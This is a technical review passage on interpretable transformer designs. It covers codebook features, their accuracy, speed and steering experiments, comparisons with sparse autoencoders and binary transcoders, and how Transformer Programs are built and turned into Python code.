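Tamkin and colleagues also tested which parts of their training recipe matter, using models with codebooks on the heads. One variant started from random weights instead of a pretrained model. Two others froze the base model's weights and trained only the codebooks, using either the original training loss or the reconstruction loss alone. The scores below are state accuracy for TokFSM and token accuracy for the other two datasets.

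| Training | TinyStories | TokFSM | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
| Random starting weights | 55.67% | 52.35% | 38.53% |
| Frozen base model, original loss | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Frozen base model, reconstruction loss only | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |

A codebook model trained from random weights does badly on WikiText-103, but an unconstrained model might too. The fine-tuning run covers about 490 million tokens, far fewer than developers normally use to pretrain a model of this size, and Tamkin and colleagues don't report an unconstrained model trained from scratch for comparison. The drop on TokFSM is harder to attribute to a lack of text, since a state machine can generate as many training sequences as needed.

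When codebooks are added to the base model and its other weights are frozen, WikiText accuracy falls from 50.52% to 31.22%. Training those weights too raises accuracy to 46.16%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The codes therefore work well only in a network that has adapted to them, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that they are "interpreting a new network rather than the original one".

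Accuracy figures can't show whether the network adapted to the codebooks only superficially or learned a different algorithm that suits discrete states better. A superficial adaptation might, for instance, keep the same algorithm and only encode each activation's magnitude in its direction.

Some codebook might still be able to describe the base model despite the frozen results, because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each variant thoroughly. Better training might narrow the gap. On TinyStories, codebooks that learned only to reconstruct activations predicted text better than codebooks trained on the prediction loss itself, which seems odd. The smaller differences also call for some caution, because the full recipe scores 46.16% on WikiText-103 here and 46.68% in the main results, and the paper does not explain why.

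### Speed

In the 410-million-parameter model, with codebooks of the default size on every head, the similarity scores take about 246 million multiplications per token, on top of roughly 410 million for the network itself. A simple implementation then needs a second matrix multiplication of the same size to add up the active codes. Tamkin and colleagues measured generation speed with this simple version and with FAISS, a software library that finds the best-matching vectors faster:

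| Model | No codebooks | Codebooks with FAISS | Codebooks without FAISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters | 57.5 tokens/s | 37.4 (−34.9%) | 27.9 (−51.5%) |
| 410M parameters | 14.8 tokens/s | 7.2 (−51.5%) | 4.6 (−68.9%) |

The slowdown therefore ranges from about 35% to 69% and is worse in the larger model. Tamkin and colleagues consider these speeds usable and expect approximate search and custom code to improve them. *Self-Ablating Transformers* cites the reduced speed as a drawback of the method. A factor of two or three may be tolerable for someone who only wants to study a network, but it is hard to justify in deployment, since the slower model also predicts no better than an ordinary 160-million-parameter model.

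Discrete states can also save computation. *Incrementally-Computable Neural Networks* (2023) added vector quantization to OPT-125M, a small language model, so that it could reuse earlier results when a document changes. In theory, this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 2.2 to 12.1. The method splits each vector into two or four chunks, with 64 codes for each chunk. With four chunks, accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 94.4% to 91.6%, which raised the error rate by half. With two chunks, accuracy fell to 90.3%, which raised the error rate by nearly three quarters.

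### Beyond 410 million parameters

The largest published language model with codebooks at every layer appears to be the 410-million-parameter model from 2023. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 kept using codebooks with language models, but in other roles.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) uses codes as training targets, so the model learns to predict upcoming concepts as well as tokens. It applies hard quantization only during training. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns a codebook from the hidden states of a frozen model, one chosen layer at a time. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* also works on existing models. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) looks for discrete states in a transformer without changing it.

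Adding a codebook after training does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the model runs without it. But this also means the model can use information that the codes leave out, which a bottleneck at every layer prevents.

The closest evidence at larger scale comes from models that are sparse but not fully discrete. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 20 billion tokens. All but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest numbers in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. The remaining numbers keep their magnitudes, so they carry more information than codes that are either on or off. Perplexity still rose from 9.33 to 11.63 in the largest model, which has 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions. An ordinary model of the same width with only eight layers did better, at 11.22.

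Takahashi and colleagues' own benchmark results make it hard to accept their conclusion that the constraint does not materially degrade performance. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 64.06% to 32.62%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it fell from 37.49% to 27.90%. A 25% increase in perplexity can evidently accompany a much larger loss of ability. Nobody knows whether codebooks do similar damage, because Tamkin and colleagues report only loss and token accuracy for their language models, along with samples of largely grammatical text. This should be checked, since a small drop in token accuracy on TokFSM accompanied a large drop in state accuracy.

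Extra width may pay for some of the cost. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, varying the width of the MLPs and the number of neurons $K$ that can be active in each at once. The loss closely followed

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the dimension of the residual stream. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 takes only about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which eight are active, and reaches a loss of 1.466. An unconstrained model with an eighth as many neurons matches it.

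Widening has a limit, because at twice that width 22.9% of the neurons were dead. The active neurons here also keep their magnitudes, and the attention heads are unconstrained, so the trade-off may be worse for codebooks.

Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that has to express its predictions through a set of concepts. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares models with and without this concept module across three orders of magnitude of computing power, and reports a small increase in loss that stays constant as the models grow. This is encouraging for interpretable models in general, but it is weak evidence about codebooks. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that the module sits between the transformer and its output step, so all the layers before it compute with ordinary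 continuous vectors. The increase in loss from a single bottleneck at the end may differ from the increase caused by one at every layer.

Nobody has published a comparison of this kind across model sizes for codebooks. At $k=8$, loss increased by 0.09 in the TinyStories model and 0.33 in the WikiText-103 model, but the models differ in size, depth and training text, any of which could explain the larger increase.

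## Whether codebook states explain the model's behaviour

A codebook model produces a list of active codes at every token. This list explains the model's behaviour only if each code stands for something a person can name and the network uses the code in line with that meaning. TokFSM, the artificial task with 100 states, is a good test of both conditions because the machine's state is known at every digit.

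### Codes that track states

Tamkin and colleagues looked at which digits activate each code in their TokFSM model with one active code per codebook. In the last three of its four MLPs, they found state codes and state-plus-digit codes. A state code is active on the second digit of one state, such as the 0 in 40. A state-plus-digit code is active on the first digit of the next state, but only after a particular state, such as a 5 that follows 40. The machine has 100 states and 686 state-plus-digit combinations, fewer than 1,000 because some of a state's ten successors start with the same digit.

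"Codebook Features" measures how reliably each state code detects its state. Suppose state 42 occurs 100 times, and a code is active at 80 of those occurrences and twice elsewhere. Its recall, the share of occurrences it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its activations that are correct, is 80/82, or 97.6%. The paper compares each code with the neuron that detects the same state most precisely, using a threshold that gives the neuron the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons 70.5%.

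The codes clearly track states, but single neurons are a weak baseline. In the pentagon example, neither neuron identifies feature P, yet a dot product with P's direction recovers it. A simple linear classifier could find such a direction, which would be a fairer baseline, but Tamkin and colleagues report no such comparison. They may also have chosen the wrong neurons. They count 128 per MLP, which is also the width of the residual stream, so these may be coordinates of the MLP's output rather than its hidden units.

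Other codes are harder to interpret. Several attention heads have codes that each activate on every state with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that such a code may be a step towards identifying the state, or a leftover with no function. One MLP code is active on the 9 in the sequence 489, whether the 9 ends the state 89 or begins a new state after 48. The researchers found no pattern in some codes.

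### Swapping in another state

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the network uses these codes by replacing the active code at a position with a code for a different state and rerunning the rest of the network. They then checked whether the prediction for the next digit changed to match the new state.

They measured the distance between two predictions $P$ and $Q$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each with their average $M$:

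$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

Suppose the old state leads to a 3 or a 7 with equal probability, and the new state to a 7 or a 9. The divergence between these predictions is 0.5 bits. If a swap changes the network's prediction to 10% for 3, 50% for 7 and 40% for 9, the divergence from the new state's prediction falls to about 0.054 bits. Dividing by the original 0.5 gives 0.11, on a scale where 1 means the swap brought the prediction no closer to the new state's and 0 means the two match exactly.

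Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction, on average, most of the way to the new state's prediction. Swapping the state-plus-digit codes made the two almost identical. Swapping the code in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the network stores the state mainly across several MLP layers. After a swap in one layer, the codes in the others still represent the old state.

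The attention swaps have a surprisingly weak effect, given that only the heads can bring the first digit of a state to the position of the second. This may be because the second digit still reaches the MLPs directly from the token's embedding, so that the MLPs receive digits that do not belong together.

This is the best causal evidence for codebooks because it measures how much of a specific, predicted change occurs. But with $k = 1$, the code is the MLP's entire output, so swapping it replaces everything the MLP writes at that position. Copying an ordinary MLP's whole output from a run on another state might also change the prediction, and Tamkin and colleagues don't report trying this in the base model. With codes, though, one fixed vector can represent a state wherever it occurs. The result also comes from the least accurate of their TokFSM models.

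### Why states share codes in later layers

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it is active for only one state, or for only one combination of a state and a digit. Purity is high in the first layer where such codes appear and declines in later layers. The last MLP uses only 247 codes for 686 state-plus-digit combinations, which also implies that some combinations share codes.

This is probably because later layers need to represent the prediction more than the state behind it. Suppose 95 is the only successor of 42 that starts with 9, and 15 is the only successor of 60 that starts with 1. After 42 and a 9, the next digit must be 5, as it must after 60 and a 1, so one code meaning "5 comes next" can serve both cases. In a machine with randomly chosen successors, about 61% of the state-plus-digit combinations should allow only one next digit, and ten codes, one per digit, would be enough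 for all of those.

In support of this explanation, Tamkin and colleagues found that three-digit sequences that activate the same code lead to much more similar predictions than random pairs of sequences do. A code can therefore have a clear meaning even when the states that activate it look unrelated, because it represents what comes next. Researchers can discover this in TokFSM by working out the correct predictions. It is much harder to tell in a language model whether a code that looks unreadable is about the output or has no single meaning.

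### Reading codes in language models

The language models have codes for many recognizable things. In the WikiText-103 model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with B, years in the 2000s and square units of area. In the TinyStories model, they found codes for fire, fighting and negative emotions. Sometimes a code activates on a word near the relevant one instead. For example, a code for fighting may be active on "the" but not on the adjacent "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information at nearby tokens and later retrieves it by attention.

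The researchers collected codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a regular expression, a text-search pattern, for each. The pattern for years beginning with 2, for example, matches a 2 followed by three more digits. Using the patterns' matches as the correct answers, they repeated the comparison between codes and neurons from TokFSM. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons.

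This test favours the codes, because Tamkin and colleagues chose codes that looked interpretable and then wrote patterns to match them. They acknowledge that this may introduce a slight bias, but note that they searched every neuron in the network for the best competitor. They put the number of neurons at 410 million, but that is the number of parameters. A network of this shape normally has about 98,000 MLP neurons, while its 384 codebooks contain up to 3.84 million codes to choose from. A fairer test would fix the patterns first and then search both codes and neurons for the best match.

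They also point out that the patterns are imperfect. The one for countries misses some countries and spellings, so the true precision of both codes and neurons is probably higher than measured. But precision does not measure how much of a category a code covers. A code that is active on only a tenth of the years beginning with 2, and on nothing else, has perfect precision.

The number of codes that have any clear meaning matters more. Tamkin and colleagues say, without giving percentages, that most codes in their single-layer models have one but many in larger models do not. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, they leave open whether more human effort would make sense of the unclear codes or better training would produce fewer of them.

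### Steering the topic

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes affect what a language model writes. They selected codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in at least one passage, read the examples that activated them, and kept the codes that appeared to follow a topic. They then forced these codes to be active at every token of a prompt and of the text the model generated from it.

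The steered models have codebooks on the heads and $k = 8$. In the milder intervention, each topic code replaces the active code that matches the head's activation least well. In the stronger one, eight copies of a topic code replace all eight active codes in the head. These are the shares of generated WikiText passages that mention the topic:

| Topic | No steering | Weakest codes replaced | All codes replaced | Topic codes |
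|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 18, in 4 heads |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 18, in 8 heads |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% | 12, in 5 heads |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% | 17, in 11 heads |

In the one-layer TinyStories model, the milder intervention was often enough. It raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often appears many words into the story, at a point where it fits, although Tamkin and colleagues describe many of the steered stories as incoherent. In the conference version of their paper, they also report steering the gender of pronouns.

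The large effects are convincing, but the smaller ones are less certain. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 passages per condition. If so, the milder intervention raised the number of passages mentioning movies from 11 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference for songs could easily be due to chance too.

Tamkin and colleagues detected topics by searching for words. A passage counted as being about video games if it contained "game", which could also refer to a football match. The search for princesses included "king", and would have counted "looking" if it matched parts of words. This might help explain why 40% of the unsteered stories passed.

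The milder intervention can also be a large change, because it replaces several active codes in any head that has several topic codes. The 18 video-game codes are in only four heads, so on average it replaces more than half of the eight active codes in each. The stronger intervention uses the same code eight times, which never happens in normal use because a codebook always picks eight different codes. It shows that a very strong push in a code's direction can produce a topic, but the code may have a different effect when it is one of eight.

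Even a perfect steering result would not show how the model writes about football when nobody intervenes. The model might rely mainly on the football codes, or they might be one of many ways it can produce the same words. One could run the model on ordinary football articles with those codes turned off and measure how much worse its predictions become. One could also swap a football code for a related one and predict the exact change, as in TokFSM. Tamkin and colleagues report neither experiment for their language models.

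### Meanings spread over several codes

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that, with $k = 8$, a code's meaning may depend on which other codes are active. For example, codes 1 and 2 together might mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. A reader who looks up code 1 alone would then find a mixture of happy scenes and cars. They argue, however, that the codebook chooses codes by cosine similarity, which is too simple a rule to allow complicated combinations.

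Although the rule for choosing codes is simple, the layers before it are more complex and train together with the codebook, so they can learn to produce activations that select useful combinations of codes. A meaning can also be spread across several heads, since later layers receive the sum of the heads' outputs. A single head has several video-game codes, which suggests that topics in this model don't each have one code. Tamkin and colleagues propose looking for codes that regularly occur together, but leave this for future work.

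The opposite problem, one code with several meanings, already occurs in TokFSM. *Codebook Features* suggests using more codes or letting $k$ vary, but says it is unclear whether either would solve it.

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) tested vector quantization in agents that learn a model of their surroundings, in the simulated environment Crafter. The codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique to a concept, and did little to separate concepts. This shows that discreteness alone does not make states interpretable, though the result may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, which are very different from these agents.

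### Sparse autoencoders

Most researchers who want readable features use sparse autoencoders instead, small networks that they train on the activations of a finished model. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the active features. A common version keeps only the $k$ largest strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

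A sparse autoencoder resembles a codebook, except that each feature has a strength and the original model stays unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben and colleagues (2024) argued that this method can resolve superposition without labelled data.

In an appendix, Tamkin and colleagues compare codebooks with this kind of autoencoder, which treats a feature as a direction. One direction can hold several features. For instance, a later layer could compute softmax$(x, 2x - 1, 5x - 7)$ from a direction's strength $x$. The first output is largest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2. Strengths are also hard to interpret, because a higher one could mean that the feature is more intense or that the network is more certain of it. A code avoids both problems because it is either active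 or not.

They also argue that important information can be hidden in weak activations, which the autoencoder's training discourages but does not prevent. This applied to the autoencoders of 2023, but less so to the TopK version, which sets every feature outside the top $k$ to exactly zero. Information can still be hidden in the strengths of the remaining features.

An autoencoder does describe the original model, but the model may use information that the reconstruction leaves out. The autoencoder's features may also differ from the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues point out that unless the true features are known, no one can verify whether an autoencoder has found them or artefacts of reconstruction. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different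 features. Tamkin and colleagues do not report whether codes are more stable.

No published work appears to compare codebook models directly with sparse autoencoders. TokFSM would be a good setting for a comparison because its true states are known. Researchers could train an autoencoder on the base model and run the same precision tests and state swaps on it.

### Discreteness on its own

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of making features discrete without changing the language model. They trained ordinary and binary versions of sparse autoencoders and of transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. In the binary versions, every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. Unlike codebooks, these autoencoders and transcoders have separate encoder and decoder weights and choose features by dot product.

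To score a transcoder feature, a language model read examples of text that activates it, wrote an explanation, and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active in other text. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary features scored at least as well as the continuous ones when every feature counted equally, but slightly worse when Quirke and colleagues weighted the features by how often they were active.

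The weighting matters because some features of the binary transcoders were active on very many tokens and made little sense. In one layer, the most common binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. If ten readable features are each active on 1% of tokens and one unreadable feature is active on 50%, then ten of the eleven features are readable, but the unreadable one accounts for five sixths of the activations.

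Quirke and colleagues suspect that forcing features to be on or off pushed the information from weak activations into these common features. Binary transcoders also increased the model's loss more when they replaced its MLPs, and Quirke and colleagues do not recommend them for most purposes. However, in a single run on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features did better even after weighting, by 0.801 to 0.658 on one score and 0.702 to 0.670 on another.

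They also removed groups of binary features from one layer and measured how much the loss increased. Removing the groups with the highest interpretability scores increased it more, but across most of the range, a group's score was unrelated to its effect on the loss. Even a perfect score can be misleading, as with one feature that scored perfectly for the explanation that it marks words about searching but was inactive on several uses of such words.

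These findings are relevant to the codebook examples because Tamkin and colleagues also found a few codes in a TinyStories model that were active extremely often. If those codes are unreadable, a catalogue of clear but rare codes explains little of what the model does. Codebook models might avoid this problem because fine-tuning lets the whole network adapt to discrete states. Testing this would require scoring a random sample of codes for readability and weighting each score by how often the code is active.

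### Quantizing a model after training

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* leaves the model unchanged. It matches each vector at layer 8 with one of 400 discrete codes and trains a decoder to predict the vectors at layer 12. The decoder also receives the original layer 8 vectors, so a good prediction does not prove that the codes carry the necessary information.

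To test the codes, the paper uses the vector that represents a whole text. It finds the code for the most important token, removes that code's direction from the vector and measures how well a small separate classifier can still label the text. The two tasks below are judging whether a film review is positive and whether a comment is toxic. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that the paper fine-tuned for these tasks, and the table gives the classifier's accuracy:

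| Direction removed | RoBERTa, films | BERT, films | RoBERTa, toxicity | BERT, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 82.5% | 91.3% | 89.8% |
| Cross-layer code | 7.8% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 73.6% |
| Code from layer 8 alone | 9.5% | 74.3% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Cluster centre | 62.7% | 77.6% | 56.3% | 75.8% |
| Autoencoder feature (2,048 features) | 22.7% | 86.5% | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Autoencoder feature (4,096 features) | 87.1% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 89.3% |

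The paper takes lower accuracy as evidence that a method found a more important concept. By this measure, the cross-layer codes beat the autoencoder features in every column. But a classifier that can no longer separate positive reviews from negative ones should score about 50%. At 7.8%, it still separates most of them but gives them the wrong labels, so a drop from 50% to 7.8% doesn't mean that more information about sentiment is gone.

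The autoencoder results are also erratic. For RoBERTa on film reviews, doubling the number of features raises the score from 22.7% to 87.1%, above its level before anything was removed. Since the labels come from a separate classifier, the test shows that a direction contains information about sentiment, but not that RoBERTa or BERT uses it.

The paper's small human study comes closer to measuring whether codes explain the model's behaviour. Fourteen people guessed whether the model had judged each of 19 film reviews positive or negative. They did not see the reviews, only word clouds of words that share a code with the review's most important word. Their guesses matched the model's answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 54.1% for word clouds from clustering and about 50% expected from random guessing. The study did not include sparse autoencoders, and Tamkin and colleagues report no test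 of whether people can predict a codebook model's behaviour from its codes.

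## How a Transformer Program is built, trained and turned into Python

A codebook model makes a head's output discrete, but not its choice of which positions to attend to. A Transformer Program makes both discrete. Everything that passes between its layers is either a value from a short list or a whole number, and each head and MLP can only apply a rule that fits in a finite table.

### A separate place for each variable

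In an ordinary transformer, every head and MLP adds its output to the same coordinates. The residual stream of a Transformer Program is instead a row of blocks, with one variable in each. A categorical variable with cardinality $k$ has a block of $k$ coordinates, one for each possible value. The coordinate for the current value is 1 and the others are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. (In codebook models, $k$ was the number of active codes. Here it is always the cardinality.)

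The input supplies two variables, the token and its position. Each head then appends a new block to the stream instead of adding to the existing ones. If there are $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the final width is

$$(2 + L \times H) \times k.$$

No layer can overwrite what an earlier layer wrote, so at the end of a run the stream still contains every intermediate result. This makes the stream easy to inspect, but every head makes it wider.

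A head chooses what to read through three gates, one each for its query, key and value. A gate is a one-hot vector $\pi$ with an entry for each variable in the stream. It determines the projection matrix

$$W = [\pi_1 I_k;\ \dots;\ \pi_m I_k]^\top,$$

where $m$ is the number of variables and $I_k$ is the identity matrix, which copies a block unchanged. If the stream holds the token and the position, the gate (0, 1) multiplies the token's block by 0 and the position's block by 1, so the head reads only the position. In an ordinary head, this matrix could mix all the coordinates in any proportion.

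### Attention as a matching rule

The head also needs a rule for which positions to attend to. Friedman and colleagues give each head a predicate matrix, a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. The rows stand for query values and the columns for key values, so the matrix assigns one key value to every query value. The attention scores are

$$S = (xW_Q)\, W_{\text{predicate}}\, (xW_K)^\top,$$

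where $x$ is the residual stream at all positions. The score $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ has the key value that position $i$ is looking for, and 0 otherwise. Friedman and colleagues call this a one-to-one mapping, but several query values can share a key value, as they do in the programs below.

The head uses hard attention, which means it picks one position and copies the value from there. An ordinary head would average over all the matching positions, and the average of two categories is not a category. If several positions match, the head picks the closest, because the network multiplies each score by a factor that falls with distance, from 1 for a neighbouring position to $1/N$ at a distance of $N$, the length of the sequence. If the factor falls evenly and $N$ is 10, a match three positions away scores 0.8 and a neighbouring match scores 1, so the head picks the neighbour. A position's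 own factor is also $1/N$, which makes attention to itself less likely.

If no position matches, the head attends to the first token, a marker that opens every sequence. The marker then serves as a "not found" value for later layers.

### The example, one token at a time

The smallest program in the paper does a simple form of in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the input. Each input alternates between letters and numbers, and within a sequence each letter is always followed by the same number. After each letter, the network must output the number that followed it earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For example, after the final "a" in "a1b2b2a", the correct output is 1.

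The network has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. There are ten token values (four letters, four numbers, padding and the start marker) and ten positions, so $k = 10$ and the stream is $(2 + 2 \times 1) \times 10 = 40$ coordinates wide. A causal mask lets each position attend only to earlier ones. These are the values of the four variables after both heads have run:

| Variable | | | | | | | | |
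|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `positions` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| `tokens` | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `attn_1_outputs` | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| `attn_2_outputs` | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

The first head uses the position as both query and key, and the token as value. Its predicate makes each position attend to the one before it, so the head copies the preceding token. Position 2, which holds a 1, now also records that an "a" came before it.

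The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 7 the token is "a", so the head attends to position 2, an earlier position where `attn_1_outputs` is "a", and copies the token there, which is 1. At position 3 the letter "b" is new, so the head has no match and copies the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". Elhage and colleagues found the same pair of heads in an ordinary two-layer transformer.

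At position 7, the 40 coordinates look like this, with the token values in the order padding, 0, 1, 2, 3, start, a, b, c, d:

```
tokens          = a    0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0
positions       = 7    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
attn_1_outputs  = 2    0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
attn_2_outputs  = 1    0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

And this is the core of the Python code that Friedman and colleagues extract for the second head, shortened and with comments added:

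```
def predicate_2(token, attn_1_output):
    if token in {"a"}:
        return attn_1_output == "a"
    # the other letters have branches of the same form

# where to look
attn_2_pattern = select_closest(attn_1_outputs, tokens, predicate_2)
# what to copy
attn_2_outputs = aggregate(attn_2_pattern, tokens)
```

The function `select_closest` applies the predicate to every pair of positions and picks the nearest match, and `aggregate` copies the value from that position. The program also depends on the causal mask, which these lines don't show. Without the mask, the "b" at position 3 would match position 4 and copy the 2, although the right answer is "unknown".

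In the code for the first head, the predicate sends positions 1 to 8 to the position before, as expected, but sends position 9 to position 0. This is harmless because position 9 is the last one in the longest sequences, and no later position uses what the head writes there. Nothing in training would have corrected the entry, so a reader who expects the head to copy the preceding token has to work out that the exception doesn't matter.

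The program gets every test sequence right. Friedman and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss on the test data, so we don't know how many of the five found this solution.

### What one head cannot express

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the design as one in which three gates and a predicate matrix completely define an attention head. A person can read such a head in full, but it can do much less than an ordinary one.

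For instance, no single head can attend to all positions up to the current one, because each query value has only one key value. The fraction counter compiled by Tracr needed such a rule, `select(indices, indices, <=)`. Allowing any number of ones in a row of the predicate matrix would permit it. Friedman and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand. This makes sense because removing the limit allows far more rules. With ten values, the number of possible predicates rises from $10^{10}$ to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

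A head also always attends to the closest match. Some algorithms need a different rule, such as choosing the most recent opening bracket at the current nesting depth. An extension of RASP handles these cases by giving every query-key pair a score. Using these scores in a Transformer Program would require the code for a head to list an ordering of all the key values for each query value. Ten key values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, whereas there are only ten ways to choose a single key value.

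Each gate selects one variable, so a head can't directly test two conditions, such as "the same letter, and in the first half of the sequence". An MLP would first have to combine the two variables into one. If each variable has ten values, there are 100 combinations, but the combined variable still has only ten values, so it can't preserve every distinction. Smolensky and colleagues write programs in their own symbolic language and compile them into transformers whose queries and keys can cover several variables at once.

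### Counting

Copying one value at a time makes it awkward to count, so Friedman and colleagues added a numerical head. It reads a categorical query and key like the other heads, but its value is a number, and it adds up the values at all matching positions:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The input contains a single numerical variable, `ones`, which is 1 at every position. A head that reads `ones` therefore counts the matches, as `selector_width` does in RASP. If there are no matches, the count is 0, so this kind of head doesn't need to fall back on the start marker.

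This differs from ordinary transformer attention, in which a head averages values instead of adding them. Tracr uses an extra layer to recover a count from the average. If a head attends equally to the start marker and to three matches, the marker gets a weight of 1/4, which an MLP can convert into a count of 3. Friedman and colleagues build counting in directly, so the model doesn't have to learn this method during training.

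Numerical heads in later layers can read the output of earlier ones. If the input is eight copies of the same token, a first head counts 8 at every position, and a second head that adds up those counts gets 64. In general, a first count can be at most the length of the longest input, and a sum of first counts can be at most the square of that length. These limits matter because the procedure that converts an MLP to code has to try every possible input. The numbers aren't learnable for the same reason. If the network could learn arbitrary real values for its numerical inputs, it might no longer be possible to list every input an MLP could receive.

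### MLPs as lookup tables

An MLP in a Transformer Program reads $\ell$ variables through gates and outputs one new categorical variable, whose value is the highest-scoring option. The MLP has one hidden layer and real-valued weights, but if each variable it reads has $k$ possible values, it can receive only $k^\ell$ different inputs. Running it once on each input gives a lookup table that can replace the network.

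Friedman and colleagues always use $\ell = 2$. With 32 values per variable, two inputs give a table of 1,024 entries, and a third would raise that to 32,768. They also decide in advance which MLPs read categories and which read numbers.

A program for the task they call double histogram shows how a count and a table work together. At each position, the network has to output how many different tokens occur exactly as often as the token at that position. For the input 0 1 1 2, the tokens 0 and 2 both occur once, and only the token 1 occurs twice:

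| Input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from a numerical head | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of the MLP | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This MLP reads the same count for both of its inputs, so its function in the code takes only one input. The function outputs 4 for a count of 0 or 1 and 0 for any higher count, so the output shows only whether the token occurs more than once. An output of 0 makes the classifier more likely to answer 1 or 2, and an output of 4 makes answers above 1 more likely. This is a sensible rule of thumb because inputs have at most eight tokens, so a token that occurs many times leaves little room for another to occur equally often.

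The 4 is an arbitrary label learned in training. A program for checking nested brackets uses a similar label. One head copies the preceding token, and an MLP reads the current and preceding brackets. The MLP outputs 13 if they are an opening bracket followed by a closing bracket of the wrong type. A head in the second layer then attends to a 13 and copies it to later positions, where it marks the sequence as already invalid.

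Interpreting such a label is a bit like interpreting a code in a codebook, since one has to find out what activates it. But the label is easier to interpret, because the MLP's table lists every input that can produce a 13, so one doesn't have to guess from examples, and every later head that uses the 13 includes it in its predicate. The outputs of heads are even easier to interpret because heads only copy values, so a head that reads letters also outputs letters.

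### The classifier is not discrete

The network produces its answer by applying a linear classifier to the final residual stream. The classifier's weights are real numbers and stay that way after training. In the slides from their conference talk, Friedman and colleagues call the part of the network before the classifier a discrete feature extractor, and the classifier continuous.

Because the variables are one-hot, the classifier is easy to write as a table, with a row for each value of each categorical variable and a column for each possible answer. The program looks up the row for each variable's current value and adds up the weights for each answer. The in-context learning program has 40 such rows, four of which apply at any position. A numerical variable has a single row, which the program multiplies by the count. The program outputs the answer with the highest total.

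*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives some of these sums for programs that rank the values in a sequence by how often they occur. In one of them, a head correctly counts two occurrences of the value 3. That count has a weight of about −4.064 for the answer 3 and 1.071 for the answer 1, so it lowers the score for 3 by 8.129 and raises the score for 1 by 2.142. Other variables also contribute to both scores.

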